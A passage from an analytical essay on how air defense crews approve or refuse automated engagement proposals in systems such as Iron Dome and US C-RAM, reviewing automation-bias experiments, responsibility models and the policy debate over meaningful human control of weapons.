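No confirmed case of US C-RAM hitting a friendly aircraft has become public, and neither has a documented near miss. The lack of reported shootdowns is some evidence that none has happened, because the military would find it hard to conceal the loss of a helicopter and its crew for two decades. Near misses could easily go unreported, since only the unit might ever know that an operator withheld fire as a helicopter crossed the line of fire, or that a burst passed behind one.

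The Army did collect the relevant data. Bloodsworth describes a team that worked around the clock to analyze all events, "successes and failures," usually within 24 hours for major ones, and sent the results to the program office over classified links. But his diagram of the process begins with an enemy attack. An operator who dismissed a false track when there was no attack would not have triggered an analysis, so even the classified files may undercount correct decisions not to fire.

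The public record of more recent use is no clearer. Shafaq News reports that the US embassy in Baghdad used C-RAM almost daily in March 2026. Operators must have judged many objects over a busy city, but the reports mostly describe drones that the gun shot down and drones that got through.

### Refusals that leave no trace

Reporters see nothing when the computer proposes a shot at gunfire, a bird or an Israeli drone and an officer correctly refuses. The other outcomes are easier to notice. When a crew wrongly fires, residents see a trail in the sky and hear an explosion. When it wrongly holds fire, a rocket may hit a house. A correct shot produces an interception, which the military readily announces.

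This means the public cannot judge from the incidents how well crews check the machine's proposals. Suppose one crew receives 20 false proposals in a year, refuses 15 and approves 5. Another receives 5 and approves them all without looking. The public sees 5 false launches in both cases, although the first crew caught three quarters of the machine's errors and the second caught none.

Israel does sometimes hold its fire. According to Fabian's article on the February 2023 launch, it normally leaves Hamas drones alone during test flights over Gaza and shoots only at those that leave the territory. Each undisturbed test flight is a decision not to fire, and the news doesn't report these flights. But this restraint follows a policy, so counting the flights would not show how often an officer looked at a proposed shot, found something wrong with it and refused.

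The public record of mistakes is also incomplete. Calcalist reports that the military has not released how many Israeli aircraft its interceptors have mistakenly targeted in the north. The public learned about the F-15 from a television report two months after the fighting. An incident at night over open country, with no casualties and no video, could easily stay secret.

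## What experiments show about people who approve a machine's advice

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many people accept them, whereas incident reports can't show how often crews catch such errors. Researchers can also look for algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment.

Both mistakes have contributed to deaths in air defense. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification equipment of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn write in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also played a part. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct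 identification of it as civilian (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task similar to air defense. Participants looked at a picture of an airplane and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They first practiced five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right.

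In the ten test rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part of the airplane was hard to see. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave its own answer, and participants could keep theirs or switch. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. In fact, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. With two possible answers, the advice was no better than a coin toss, but participants had no way of knowing this.

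Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI switched about 20 percent of the time when the advice came from an algorithm. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a little knowledge and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine.

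Less skilled participants also switched more often. Those who got every practice picture wrong switched their answers on an algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every picture right. But the average practice score was only 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by following advice that is right half the time, so much of this switching did no harm. The switching rates therefore measure how much people relied on the advice rather than how often it misled them.

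The experiment offers only limited evidence about time pressure. In the harder rounds, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on an algorithm's advice, after adjustment for other factors. But those rounds both gave people 3 fewer seconds and hid more of the airplane, so the result can't separate the two effects.

The experiment also differed from a real console in the order of events. Participants committed to an answer before they received any advice, and the time limit applied to that first answer. An Iron Dome officer sees the computer's proposal first and has to judge it before the decision window closes, so he may never form his own opinion for the proposal to contradict. The experiment therefore probably understates how strongly a proposal would influence him.

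### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the airplane to check the AI's answer.

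The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the machine's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 percent, and the civilians in 143 of 1,592, or 9 percent. Those totals include trials in which the advice was right. After adjustment for differences between the groups, cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, even with the evidence in front of them.

That rate also includes trials in which participants had made the same mistake as the machine and had no correct answer to give up. During practice, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in these trials were as accurate, cadets gave up a correct answer in about 10 percent of the cases where the machine contradicted it, and civilians in about 35 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the practice pictures were clearer and had no time limit.

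Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The figure is probably far too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and an AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, so there were roughly 524 easy trials with AI advice. The 516 trials in the count must therefore include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet had agreed with the AI from the start. Cadets seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice when they gave the right answer, received the same answer from the AI and kept theirs.

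The finding that cadets showed less automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI explain it, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. Knowledge of AI, trust in AI and practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, all attended one American institution and volunteered for a little course credit.

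Cadets paid more attention than civilians to what they heard about the machine. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. The civilians' rates were almost the same in both cases. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact levels. If air defense officers respond the same way, a commander could make them more skeptical by telling them when technicians have raised the system's sensitivity, as they did in the weeks around the false launch of March 2018.

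The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A counter-RAM crew would make this error if it overlooked a rocket the computer had wrongly dismissed. Nothing on the screen would prompt the crew to check that rocket, so the rates for accepting wrong advice don't measure how often crews would miss one.

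### The operator's share of the outcome

A crew may also contribute so little that the result would be nearly the same without them. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to measure a person's contribution. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organization gives a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual effect on what happens. A battle captain can have full role responsibility for firing a gun but very little causal responsibility.

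Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If Y is the machine's output and Z is the final action, the human share is

share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the machine's output. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterward, which must come from the person. If the operator always does what the machine proposes, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the action is unrelated to the machine's output, all of the uncertainty remains and the share is 1.

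Suppose the machine proposes firing on half of the tracks and holding fire on the rest, and the operator departs from 2 percent of its proposals of either kind. The final actions are still evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Z|Y) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14

The operator's share is therefore about 0.14. The table gives the result for other rates of departure.

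| Proposals the operator departs from | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The last two rows show a flaw in using the share to measure good control. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin departs from half of the proposals and gets the highest possible score. One who always does the opposite of each proposal gets 0, because the machine's output still completely determines the action. The share doesn't depend on whether a departure was right. If the machine is wrong 0.2 percent of the time and an operator corrects every error, the share is 0.02, even though the operator does the job perfectly. An operator who departs from 2 percent of proposals at random scores seven times as high but makes the system worse.

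The crew's share also depends on how often the machine proposes a shot. In 2014, about 18 percent of projectiles threatened population centers. If the machine proposes firing on 18 percent of tracks, and the crew refuses 2 percent of those shots but never forces a shot the machine did not propose, the crew's share is about 0.04, less than a third of its share in the even split with the same refusal rate.

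### When a person has something to add

Douer and Meyer applied their model to a hypothetical weapon that sorts objects into targets and things it should leave alone. The operator and the machine each observe a different property of the object, and each can be wrong. The operator combines both pieces of information to choose the best action. A sensitivity score measures how well each can tell the two kinds of object apart.

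The calculated human share falls quickly as the machine gets better. It drops below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and approaches 0 when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 percent if both are good and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to the operator's own judgment.

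A counter-RAM crew is probably at both ends of this scale, depending on the judgment. The computer predicts impact points far better than a person can, so the crew's share in that judgment should be close to 0. Crews who recheck a track on the software's own radar data also lack the separate information that the model assumes. They may have such information about whether a helicopter is in the way, so their share in that judgment could be high. Whether the crew has a useful role therefore depends more on what information they receive than on which button they press.

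Operators should also rely less on a machine when its threshold for firing differs from their own, even if it is much better at telling targets apart. A machine set to fire on weak evidence, for instance, will often propose shots that a more cautious operator would reject. In one example, the operator's share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent when the two thresholds are very different. This assumes that operators may apply their own preferences, and a standing order to take no chances removes most of that freedom.

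In this model, an operator in the loop and an operator on the loop can have the same share, because both receive the same information and can produce the same action. But the model leaves out time, and the two arrangements differ most when the operator runs out of time. For short-range rockets, this is probably the model's most serious limitation. Douer and Meyer acknowledge the omission and suggest adding limits on how fast a person can take in information.

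The share is an average over many events, so it can't be used to determine who was responsible for a particular shot. Douer and Meyer discuss another measure, for single events, which gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that person's choice to decide the outcome. If a missile could not launch without an officer's approval, and the approval was enough to launch it, N is 0 and the score is 1, whether or not the officer looked at the screen. If a second operator would have fired anyway, N is 1 and the score is one half. An officer can therefore be fully responsible for each launch by this measure while having almost no share in the overall pattern of launches. A later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), also deals with causal responsibility for past events.

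### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

The calculated shares assume that people make the best possible use of a machine. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether they do. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle for up to 30 seconds and had to decide whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items were usually longer, but the two groups overlapped in length, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed the machine's classification.

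Half of the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Each student did 100 trials with a more accurate machine and 100 with a less accurate one. They gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Afterward they rated how much they had contributed.

| Student's accuracy alone | Machine's accuracy | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
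|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| About 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| About 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| About 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

In three of the four combinations, the measured share was fairly close to the calculated share. The exception was the less accurate students with the more accurate machine. They should have followed the light almost every time, but their measured share was nearly four times the calculated share. Together with the machine, they performed about as well as someone who is right 84 percent of the time. The machine alone was right 87 percent of the time, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light.

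Here the students trusted the machine too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability. An air defense officer who overruled the computer's predicted impact point on instinct would be making the same mistake, and people could die as a result.

The students' ratings of their own contribution followed the same order as the measured shares, which gives some support to soldiers' accounts of how much they add. But the students saw after every trial whether they had been right, while a crew that refuses a shot or fires at an unclear object may never find out. The students' ratings also depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. Soldiers may therefore underrate their own part if they admire the system and overrate it if they distrust the system.

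Douer and Meyer ran a second experiment with 30 students, who all did the hard version of the task. One of the machines caught 99.6 percent of defective items but also flagged 65 percent of intact ones, somewhat like an air defense system on a very sensitive setting. The calculated human share was 73 percent with that machine and 12 percent with a machine whose threshold matched the students' interests. Douer and Meyer report that the calculated shares correlated strongly with what people did and felt across both experiments.

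Neither experiment resembled an attack. Thirty seconds is longer than most windows calculated for short-range rockets, and the inspectors judged only one item at a time. They also had independent evidence in the rectangle, while an operator who sees only the computer's map has none.

### The screen that US C-RAM crews use

Good information helps a crew only if they can find it in time. Oo, Dove and colleagues studied this problem in FAAD C2, the command software of US C-RAM, in *Securing the Skies* (2025). The team, from West Point's systems engineering department, took two six-hour training sessions, which they call comparable to what soldiers get before deploying to a combat zone. The comparison presumably covers only software training, since the Ohio soldiers at Bagram had trained for three months.

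The team consulted recently deployed operators, senior trainers, the Army office responsible for the system, developers at its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, and engineers from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. The team identified ten user needs and recorded each as a short statement of what an operator wants and why. Northrop Grumman was already working on four of them, and the team pursued the other six. The team tried out changes on a simulator, mainly in a scenario where several kinds of air threat attack a base.

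Three of the needs show what operators had to do while deciding:

- An unknown aircraft appeared in yellow until the operator assessed it, and the operator had to pick out the dangerous ones. The new version automatically opens an information box for new tracks that are hostile or suspect.
- Operators had to remember how much ammunition each weapon had left or click through menus to find out. A new tab lists all the weapons available to them.
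- Urgent alerts did not stand out enough. Northrop Grumman changed them from orange to red, and the team wanted safety warnings, authorizations to engage and urgent notices to be easy to tell apart.

The last change could matter a great deal to a helicopter, because a hurried operator may treat a warning about a friendly aircraft as a routine request to fire if the two look much alike. The automatic box saves time by directing attention to the track the software ranks as most dangerous, but it may also draw attention away from an aircraft the software has assessed wrongly.

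The team scored the old and new versions on 16 measures, including time to a firing decision, number of clicks and operator satisfaction, then weighted them by importance and combined them into a score out of 100. The old interface scored 56.53 and the version with all six changes scored 69.19. Because the score mixes speed with satisfaction and depends on weights the team chose, the 22 percent increase does not measure the change in crews' speed or error rate. The paper does not report how many people took part in the tests or how long their decisions took.

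Oo and colleagues had not tested the changes in the field, though two of the six were in testing at an Army proving ground in Arizona. Their study is better evidence of what hinders operators than of how much a new screen helps. It also does not show whether operators reject more bad proposals with the new version, which would require a test with deliberate errors.

### From the laboratory to the console

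These experiments suggest that real crews will accept some wrong proposals even when they can see evidence against them. Training may reduce the number, but the cadets still accepted some. Crews will probably also sometimes overrule a machine that performs better than they do. The exact rates from the experiments should not be applied to Iron Dome or US C-RAM.

Real crews are more experienced than the participants. The cadets had five practice pictures, while the Ohio soldiers practiced 250 engagements. That much practice could make crews better at spotting a strange track or quicker to approve one.

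In the airplane task, accepting wrong advice was an error. An officer, however, may be right to fire at a track that is probably false, because failing to fire at a real threat can do more harm than an unnecessary shot. Scoring officers' approvals the way the experiment did would therefore mislabel some sound decisions as automation bias. The airplane task is a better guide when a friendly aircraft may be in the way, since approving a wrong shot could then kill people too.

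The biggest difference may be how often the machine is wrong. It was wrong in about half of the airplane trials and in 13 or 31 percent of the main factory trials. FAAD C2 has supported more than 400 interceptions without hitting a friendly aircraft, according to Army figures that Oo and colleagues cite. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Crews who have seen hundreds of correct proposals may therefore be more likely than the cadets to approve a wrong one.

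Researchers use so many errors to keep their experiments to a practical size. To reliably detect the difference between a group that accepts 8 percent of false proposals and one that accepts 18 percent, they would need roughly 180 false proposals per group. If only 1 proposal in 200 were false, each group would have to judge about 36,000 proposals. A military could collect that many judgments in simulators over several years, but it would be impractical for a university study that has volunteers for one afternoon.

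The effect of very short deadlines is the hardest to estimate. Results from the harder airplane rounds fit the expectation that pressure encourages approval, but participants still had at least 7 seconds, while some Iron Dome decisions take 3 to 5 seconds. Extending the trend to such short deadlines would be a guess, because people may stop checking altogether when they don't have time to finish.

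Computer simulations can fill this gap only if someone measures how people perform. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, models an air defense engagement in which people decide under low stress, software assists them under moderate stress, and the process is fully automated under high stress. The report leaves the timing of human decisions for future work. Its simulations can show how automation saves time in a model, but they don't measure how well a real officer judges a proposal in the seconds that remain.

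## Whether approval in seconds counts as human control

Diplomats, soldiers and scholars have argued since the early 2010s about how much a person must do before an approval counts as control. Experiments can show how often people accept a machine's wrong advice, but they can't settle this question. The debate has mostly been about future weapons, but its participants also disagree about Iron Dome and the Phalanx. Some consider the crew's approval a formality, while others consider it a real judgment. A third group thinks the control that matters comes earlier, from a system's designers and commanders.

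### Meaningful human control

Much of the argument is about the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting human control at the center of the debate by proposing it as a legal requirement for individual attacks. The phrase includes "meaningful" because a person can be present without controlling anything. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), some states added words such as "meaningful" or "effective" to stress that control should not be illusory.

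Governments debate the idea at UN talks in Geneva on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point, reports that over 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind in March 2026. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Neither phrase specifies how much time, in seconds, or what information an operator needs. According to Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36 itself called such terms "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules to give it substance.

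*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) divides human control into three elements. The technological element covers limits built into the weapon, such as the types of target it can attack. The conditional element covers limits on where, when and for how long people use it. The decision-making element covers what the person at the weapon understands and can do. In Iron Dome, these correspond to software that looks for ballistic tracks, a map of defended areas, and an officer who approves the shot. The dispute is largely about whether the software and the map can make up for how little time the officer has to think.

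### The case that approval is a formality

Human Rights Watch criticized Iron Dome's approval step in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. In a passage that Bode and Watts quote, it wrote that human involvement in such systems, "when it exists at all," amounts to accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. It saw these systems as precursors of weapons that would need no human involvement.

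Bode and Watts examined 28 air defense systems, including Iron Dome and the Phalanx, and concluded that in some situations human control had become meaningless. The systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and control has come to mean less over the decades as designers handed one task after another to machines. A naval gunner in the Second World War had a sight that corrected for the target's movement, but he still followed the plane by hand, whereas an Iron Dome officer receives the target, its path and the proposed shot from the computer. Bode and Watts argue that no one openly decided that the officer's remaining role was enough, and that armed forces made it normal by practicing it. Diplomats who ignore this may end up with a treaty standard that existing practice has already undercut.

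They also argue that at machine speed, a requirement for approval turns into a "time-restricted veto", in which the person has only a moment to object. This doesn't describe how Iron Dome's equipment works if officials are right that nothing launches without approval. In the earlier example of 20 rockets in ten seconds, a crew approving shots one at a time would leave at least 14 rockets unopposed, while a crew with a veto would let the system fire at all 20. The claim is more plausible as a description of the officer's thinking, because under a policy of taking no chances with civilians, the officer approves unless something looks wrong.

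Bode and Watts say that for control to be meaningful, operators must understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak, and the situation around them, and must be able to scrutinize the system's choice. They should also be able to abort. The 2018 launch at machine-gun fire near Zikim probably fails the scrutiny requirement, because the crew had five seconds and no known means of telling bullets from rockets. Lieutenant Kisilov's decision at Eilat meets that requirement better, because he had time to ask a technician for a second reading.

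Their argument fits counter-RAM defense better than their evidence does. They study in depth the destruction of three airliners and the Patriot's two hits on allied aircraft in 2003. To avoid those mistakes, operators had to establish what an aircraft was and whose it was, which they seldom need to do for a mortar bomb. Studying failures also can't show how often operators prevented one.

The United States opposes a fixed treaty standard, but it has made one of the critics' best points. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the UN talks, says an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" if he is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. Even so, the paper expects the case for autonomous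 functions to grow, and says machines can hit incoming projectiles with much greater speed and accuracy than a human gunner. Bode and Watts would protect the operator's role at the moment of firing, but the American paper treats judgment and control as separate, so more control over the weapon would not necessarily produce more judgment.

### Whether a drilled response can be a judgment

Officials who defend the approval step say that people make the decisions. Lord Astor of Hever, answering a parliamentary question to the UK defense ministry in 2014, said a human assesses every target in British operations and authorizes every release of weapons. He said humans also find the target, except with the Phalanx, but a person must still authorize it to fire. Patel says an Iron Dome operator can overrule the computer either way. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous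 weapons, wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and the Phalanx seem to remain under meaningful human control. According to Bode and Watts, it reasoned that both systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions instead of people, and allow a human override.

The right to overrule the machine is of little use to an operator who has no time to think. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter on responsibility for autonomous weapons, the philosopher Devitt (2023) considers the military's likely reply that training can speed up ethical decisions. She accepts this up to a point for quick, intuitive responses, but not for slow, reflective reasoning. If judgment requires reflective reasoning, an officer with three to five seconds to decide can hardly exercise it.

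That requirement is too strict, because a person can make a judgment without deliberating. A soccer referee who blows the whistle for offside within a second has made one, since his response depended on the right facts and he would have kept quiet if the striker had been a step further back. An officer's fast approval can also be a judgment if the officer would have held fire on seeing a helicopter in the way, but it was a reflex if the officer would have approved anyway.

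An army could use a simulator to test whether crews exercise judgment when they approve shots in seconds. Suppose two crews each face 250 proposed shots, 12 of which have a friendly aircraft in the line of fire. The first crew refuses 11 of those 12 and 2 of the other 238. The second refuses 1 of the 12 and 12 of the other 238. Both crews refuse 13 shots and may be equally quick, but only the first is distinguishing the shots that endanger an aircraft from the rest.

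People can also exercise judgment when applying rules that someone else wrote. A court applies laws written by a parliament, but still has to decide whether a case fits them. However, a rule can be so broad that it leaves nothing to decide. Haimovich's rule that anything launched toward Israel is a threat came close to that, because a crew had little to judge except whether an aircraft was in the way.

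The power to abort gives a crew a second chance, as in the reported self-destruction of the Tamir that was closing on an Israeli F-15. In a paper for the UN talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019) says that a person supervising a weapon needs enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. It warns that supervision is "not a panacea", because operators may trust the machine too much, lose track of the situation or feel removed from the consequences. For a crew facing a barrage, losing track of the situation is probably the most serious of these risks.

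### Control through design and command

If the last few seconds leave too little time to think, people could do the thinking earlier. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and argues that once a military fields a system, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed. It recommends that developers document a system's known failure modes and appropriate uses before the government awards a contract. "Largely fixed" is too strong for Iron Dome, since its engineers can update the software within days or hours and commanders can change its sensitivity. The claim is more accurate for the radar's limits, because an officer looking at the radar's data can't distinguish two objects that the radar can't tell apart.

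Devitt suggests an "advance control directive", modeled on the advance care directive in which a patient sets out what treatment to give if he or she can no longer decide. The people responsible for a weapon would set out what it may do when events move too fast for them. They would prepare by running the system in simulation, slowed down enough to examine each of its decisions. A salvo of 20 rockets might leave a crew 24 seconds in all, while a planning group could spend five minutes on each rocket, or an hour and 40 minutes in total, and bring in pilots, lawyers and engineers.

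The comparison with medicine fails on consent, because a patient decides about his or her own body, while a commander who sets a threshold decides about villagers and pilots who have had no say. The Bedouin citizens who suspected that Iron Dome's map marked their homes as open ground could not check it, and the judges did not see it either. People affected by careful advance planning can therefore find it harder to challenge than a mistake at the console, which may at least leave a visible trail in the sky.

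Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter on military robots in general, that "meaningful human control" has become a limiting idea because it assumes that people will micromanage machines with little autonomy. They prefer mission command, in which a leader states an operation's purpose, acceptable risk and intended result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Much of this describes Iron Dome quite well, since commanders choose what to defend and how readily to fire, and the battery deals with the individual rockets.

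But mission command also relies on subordinates who take the initiative when their orders don't fit the situation. A lieutenant ordered to protect a town knows that shooting down an Israeli jet would defeat the purpose. Software has only the no-fire zones and identification data that someone has given it. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. In an Iron Dome battery, the officer at the console is best placed to take that initiative. If their model is accepted, it is a reason to keep the final approval and to reserve it for cases that the orders don't cover.

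Control by command also changes what a person has to know. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, as one use of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon. A land-based Phalanx in automatic mode would work this way. The officer who switches it on can't know about mortar rounds that haven't been fired yet, so the officer has to judge whether the gun will engage mortar rounds and nothing else that flies past. This is more reasonable to judge in advance for mortar rounds than for drones, which vary far more in how they fly.

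CNA (2018), a study by an American research center, recommends that the UN talks focus on outcomes instead of processes such as human control. US C-RAM looks good by that standard, with more than 400 interceptions and no friendly aircraft hit, according to the Army. But zero accidents in 400 interceptions is statistically compatible with a true accident rate of up to about 0.75 percent. If a friendly aircraft was near the line of fire in only 20 of the 400, the risk in such cases could be as high as 14 percent. When dangerous situations are rare, a good outcome may show only that they have not yet come up, so the process is still worth examining.

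### Aircraft and weapons that nobody foresaw

One objection to control in advance is that nobody can write a rule for everything. CEPA argues that attackers learn Iron Dome's preset limits and fire outside them, and that updates come too slowly during the heaviest fighting. It calls soldiers the only "self-learning" systems an army has. The main barrage of October 7 lasted four hours, so the days or hours Patel describes, though quick for weapons development, could be too long.

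Supporters of advance control can reply that a rule doesn't have to foresee each aircraft, because it can forbid the gun to fire within a certain angle of any aircraft. A rule can also set when the system must hand over to a person. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an Australian surveillance vessel that sails by itself until it needs to avoid a collision, when a remote operator takes over. An air defense system could similarly fire at ordinary rockets by itself and leave the decision on unusual ones to the crew. If 18 of 20 rockets were ordinary, the crew could give most of its time to the other two.

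This works only when the computer detects that a case is unusual. Near Zikim it did not, and the officer's approval didn't catch the error either. To improve on the advance settings, the officer needs outside information, such as word that a helicopter is taking off.

If the control tower reports that a helicopter has taken off, another officer can bar the gun from that part of the sky before anyone has fired a mortar. A helicopter flying at 60 meters per second takes a little over a minute to cross the 4-kilometer-wide circle that a land-based Phalanx covers, so the gun can't fire in that direction for a minute or more, even when the helicopter is well clear of the shot. Approval at the last second can be more selective, provided that the approving officer knows where the helicopter is.

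### When the target is a projectile

Many people who want strict human control over weapons make an exception for shooting down rockets. According to Breaking Defense (2021), General John Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, believed a human must be involved in decisions to have "a lethal effect against another human". The article gives US C-RAM as an example of automated fire that the military already accepts. Devitt notes that the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that select people as targets, though it also wants effective supervision of the others.

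The exception is reasonable when compared with the use of Lavender, another Israeli system, which generated tens of thousands of human targets in Gaza. According to the Lieber Institute, operators often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, with a reported error rate of 10 percent, and frequently did little more than rubber-stamp the system's output. Kisilov had only 14 seconds at Eilat. But a Lavender operator had to judge whether a person was a fighter, which 20 seconds of checking can hardly establish, and a wrong approval could kill that person and a family. An officer who wrongly approves a Tamir usually wastes a missile, while delay puts people in danger. The time spent on an approval is a poor measure of its quality unless one also knows what the person has to find out.

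American policy reflects the same distinction. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023, normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It exempts weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against time-critical or saturation attacks, if they attack only objects and an operator supervises them. The operator can override the weapon but does not have to approve each shot.

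A rule based on the intended target doesn't protect people the machine misidentifies as that target. The Patriot batteries that killed three American and British pilots in 2003 were in automated mode, according to Breaking Defense, and their operators were defending against missiles. For a crew near an airfield, who might be in the line of fire matters more than what the gun is meant to hit.

Falling debris also weakens the exception. Before a drone is shot down over Baghdad, someone has to weigh the danger from the fragments against the danger from the drone, which is a judgment about human lives even though the target is a machine.

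The exception's wording covers drones, since nobody is on board, but much of its justification doesn't apply to them. A drone's path doesn't identify it, and a crew often has time to ask whose it is. The Lieber Institute suggests that a defensive counter-drone system under heavy threat may need less human input in real time than an attack drone over a city. That is sensible for a swarm, but there is less excuse for leaving the decision to a machine when the target is a single unidentified drone, which may well be friendly.

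The exception also ends where the defense turns to the people who fired, as when US C-RAM locates a mortar team for a strike.

### What must be judged, when and by whom

Bode and Watts hold that a person has to judge the specific target. Defenders of the crews would let an officer rely on the computer for the impact point and look only for reasons not to fire. Devitt and Hepworth and colleagues are more concerned with whether the instructions are sound, including what the system does when they don't fit the situation. They disagree most clearly about an ordinary rocket in clear airspace. If the officer's approval adds nothing to the computer's calculation, Bode and Watts consider it a failure of control, while the others consider it a sensible division of labor.

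They disagree about when humans should exercise control because each expects the decisive information at a different moment. The shape of a town is known years ahead, a military exercise perhaps a day ahead and a helicopter's takeoff a minute ahead, while a rocket's path becomes clear only in flight. Control through advance settings works best for the first two. Last-second approval is hardest to replace when a fact emerges after commanders have configured the system and the computer has no access to that fact.

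Deciding who must judge also determines who has to answer for a mistake. Devitt holds that people are not morally responsible for results they could not have foreseen. That would excuse an officer who had five seconds and a convincing false track, but not a commander who had raised the sensitivity knowing that gunfire could trigger the system. Bode and Watts object to leaving the officer formally in charge of a task nobody could do well. If commanders claim to control the system through its settings, they also have to accept the blame when a crew follows those settings and fires at a target that isn't there or at friendly forces.
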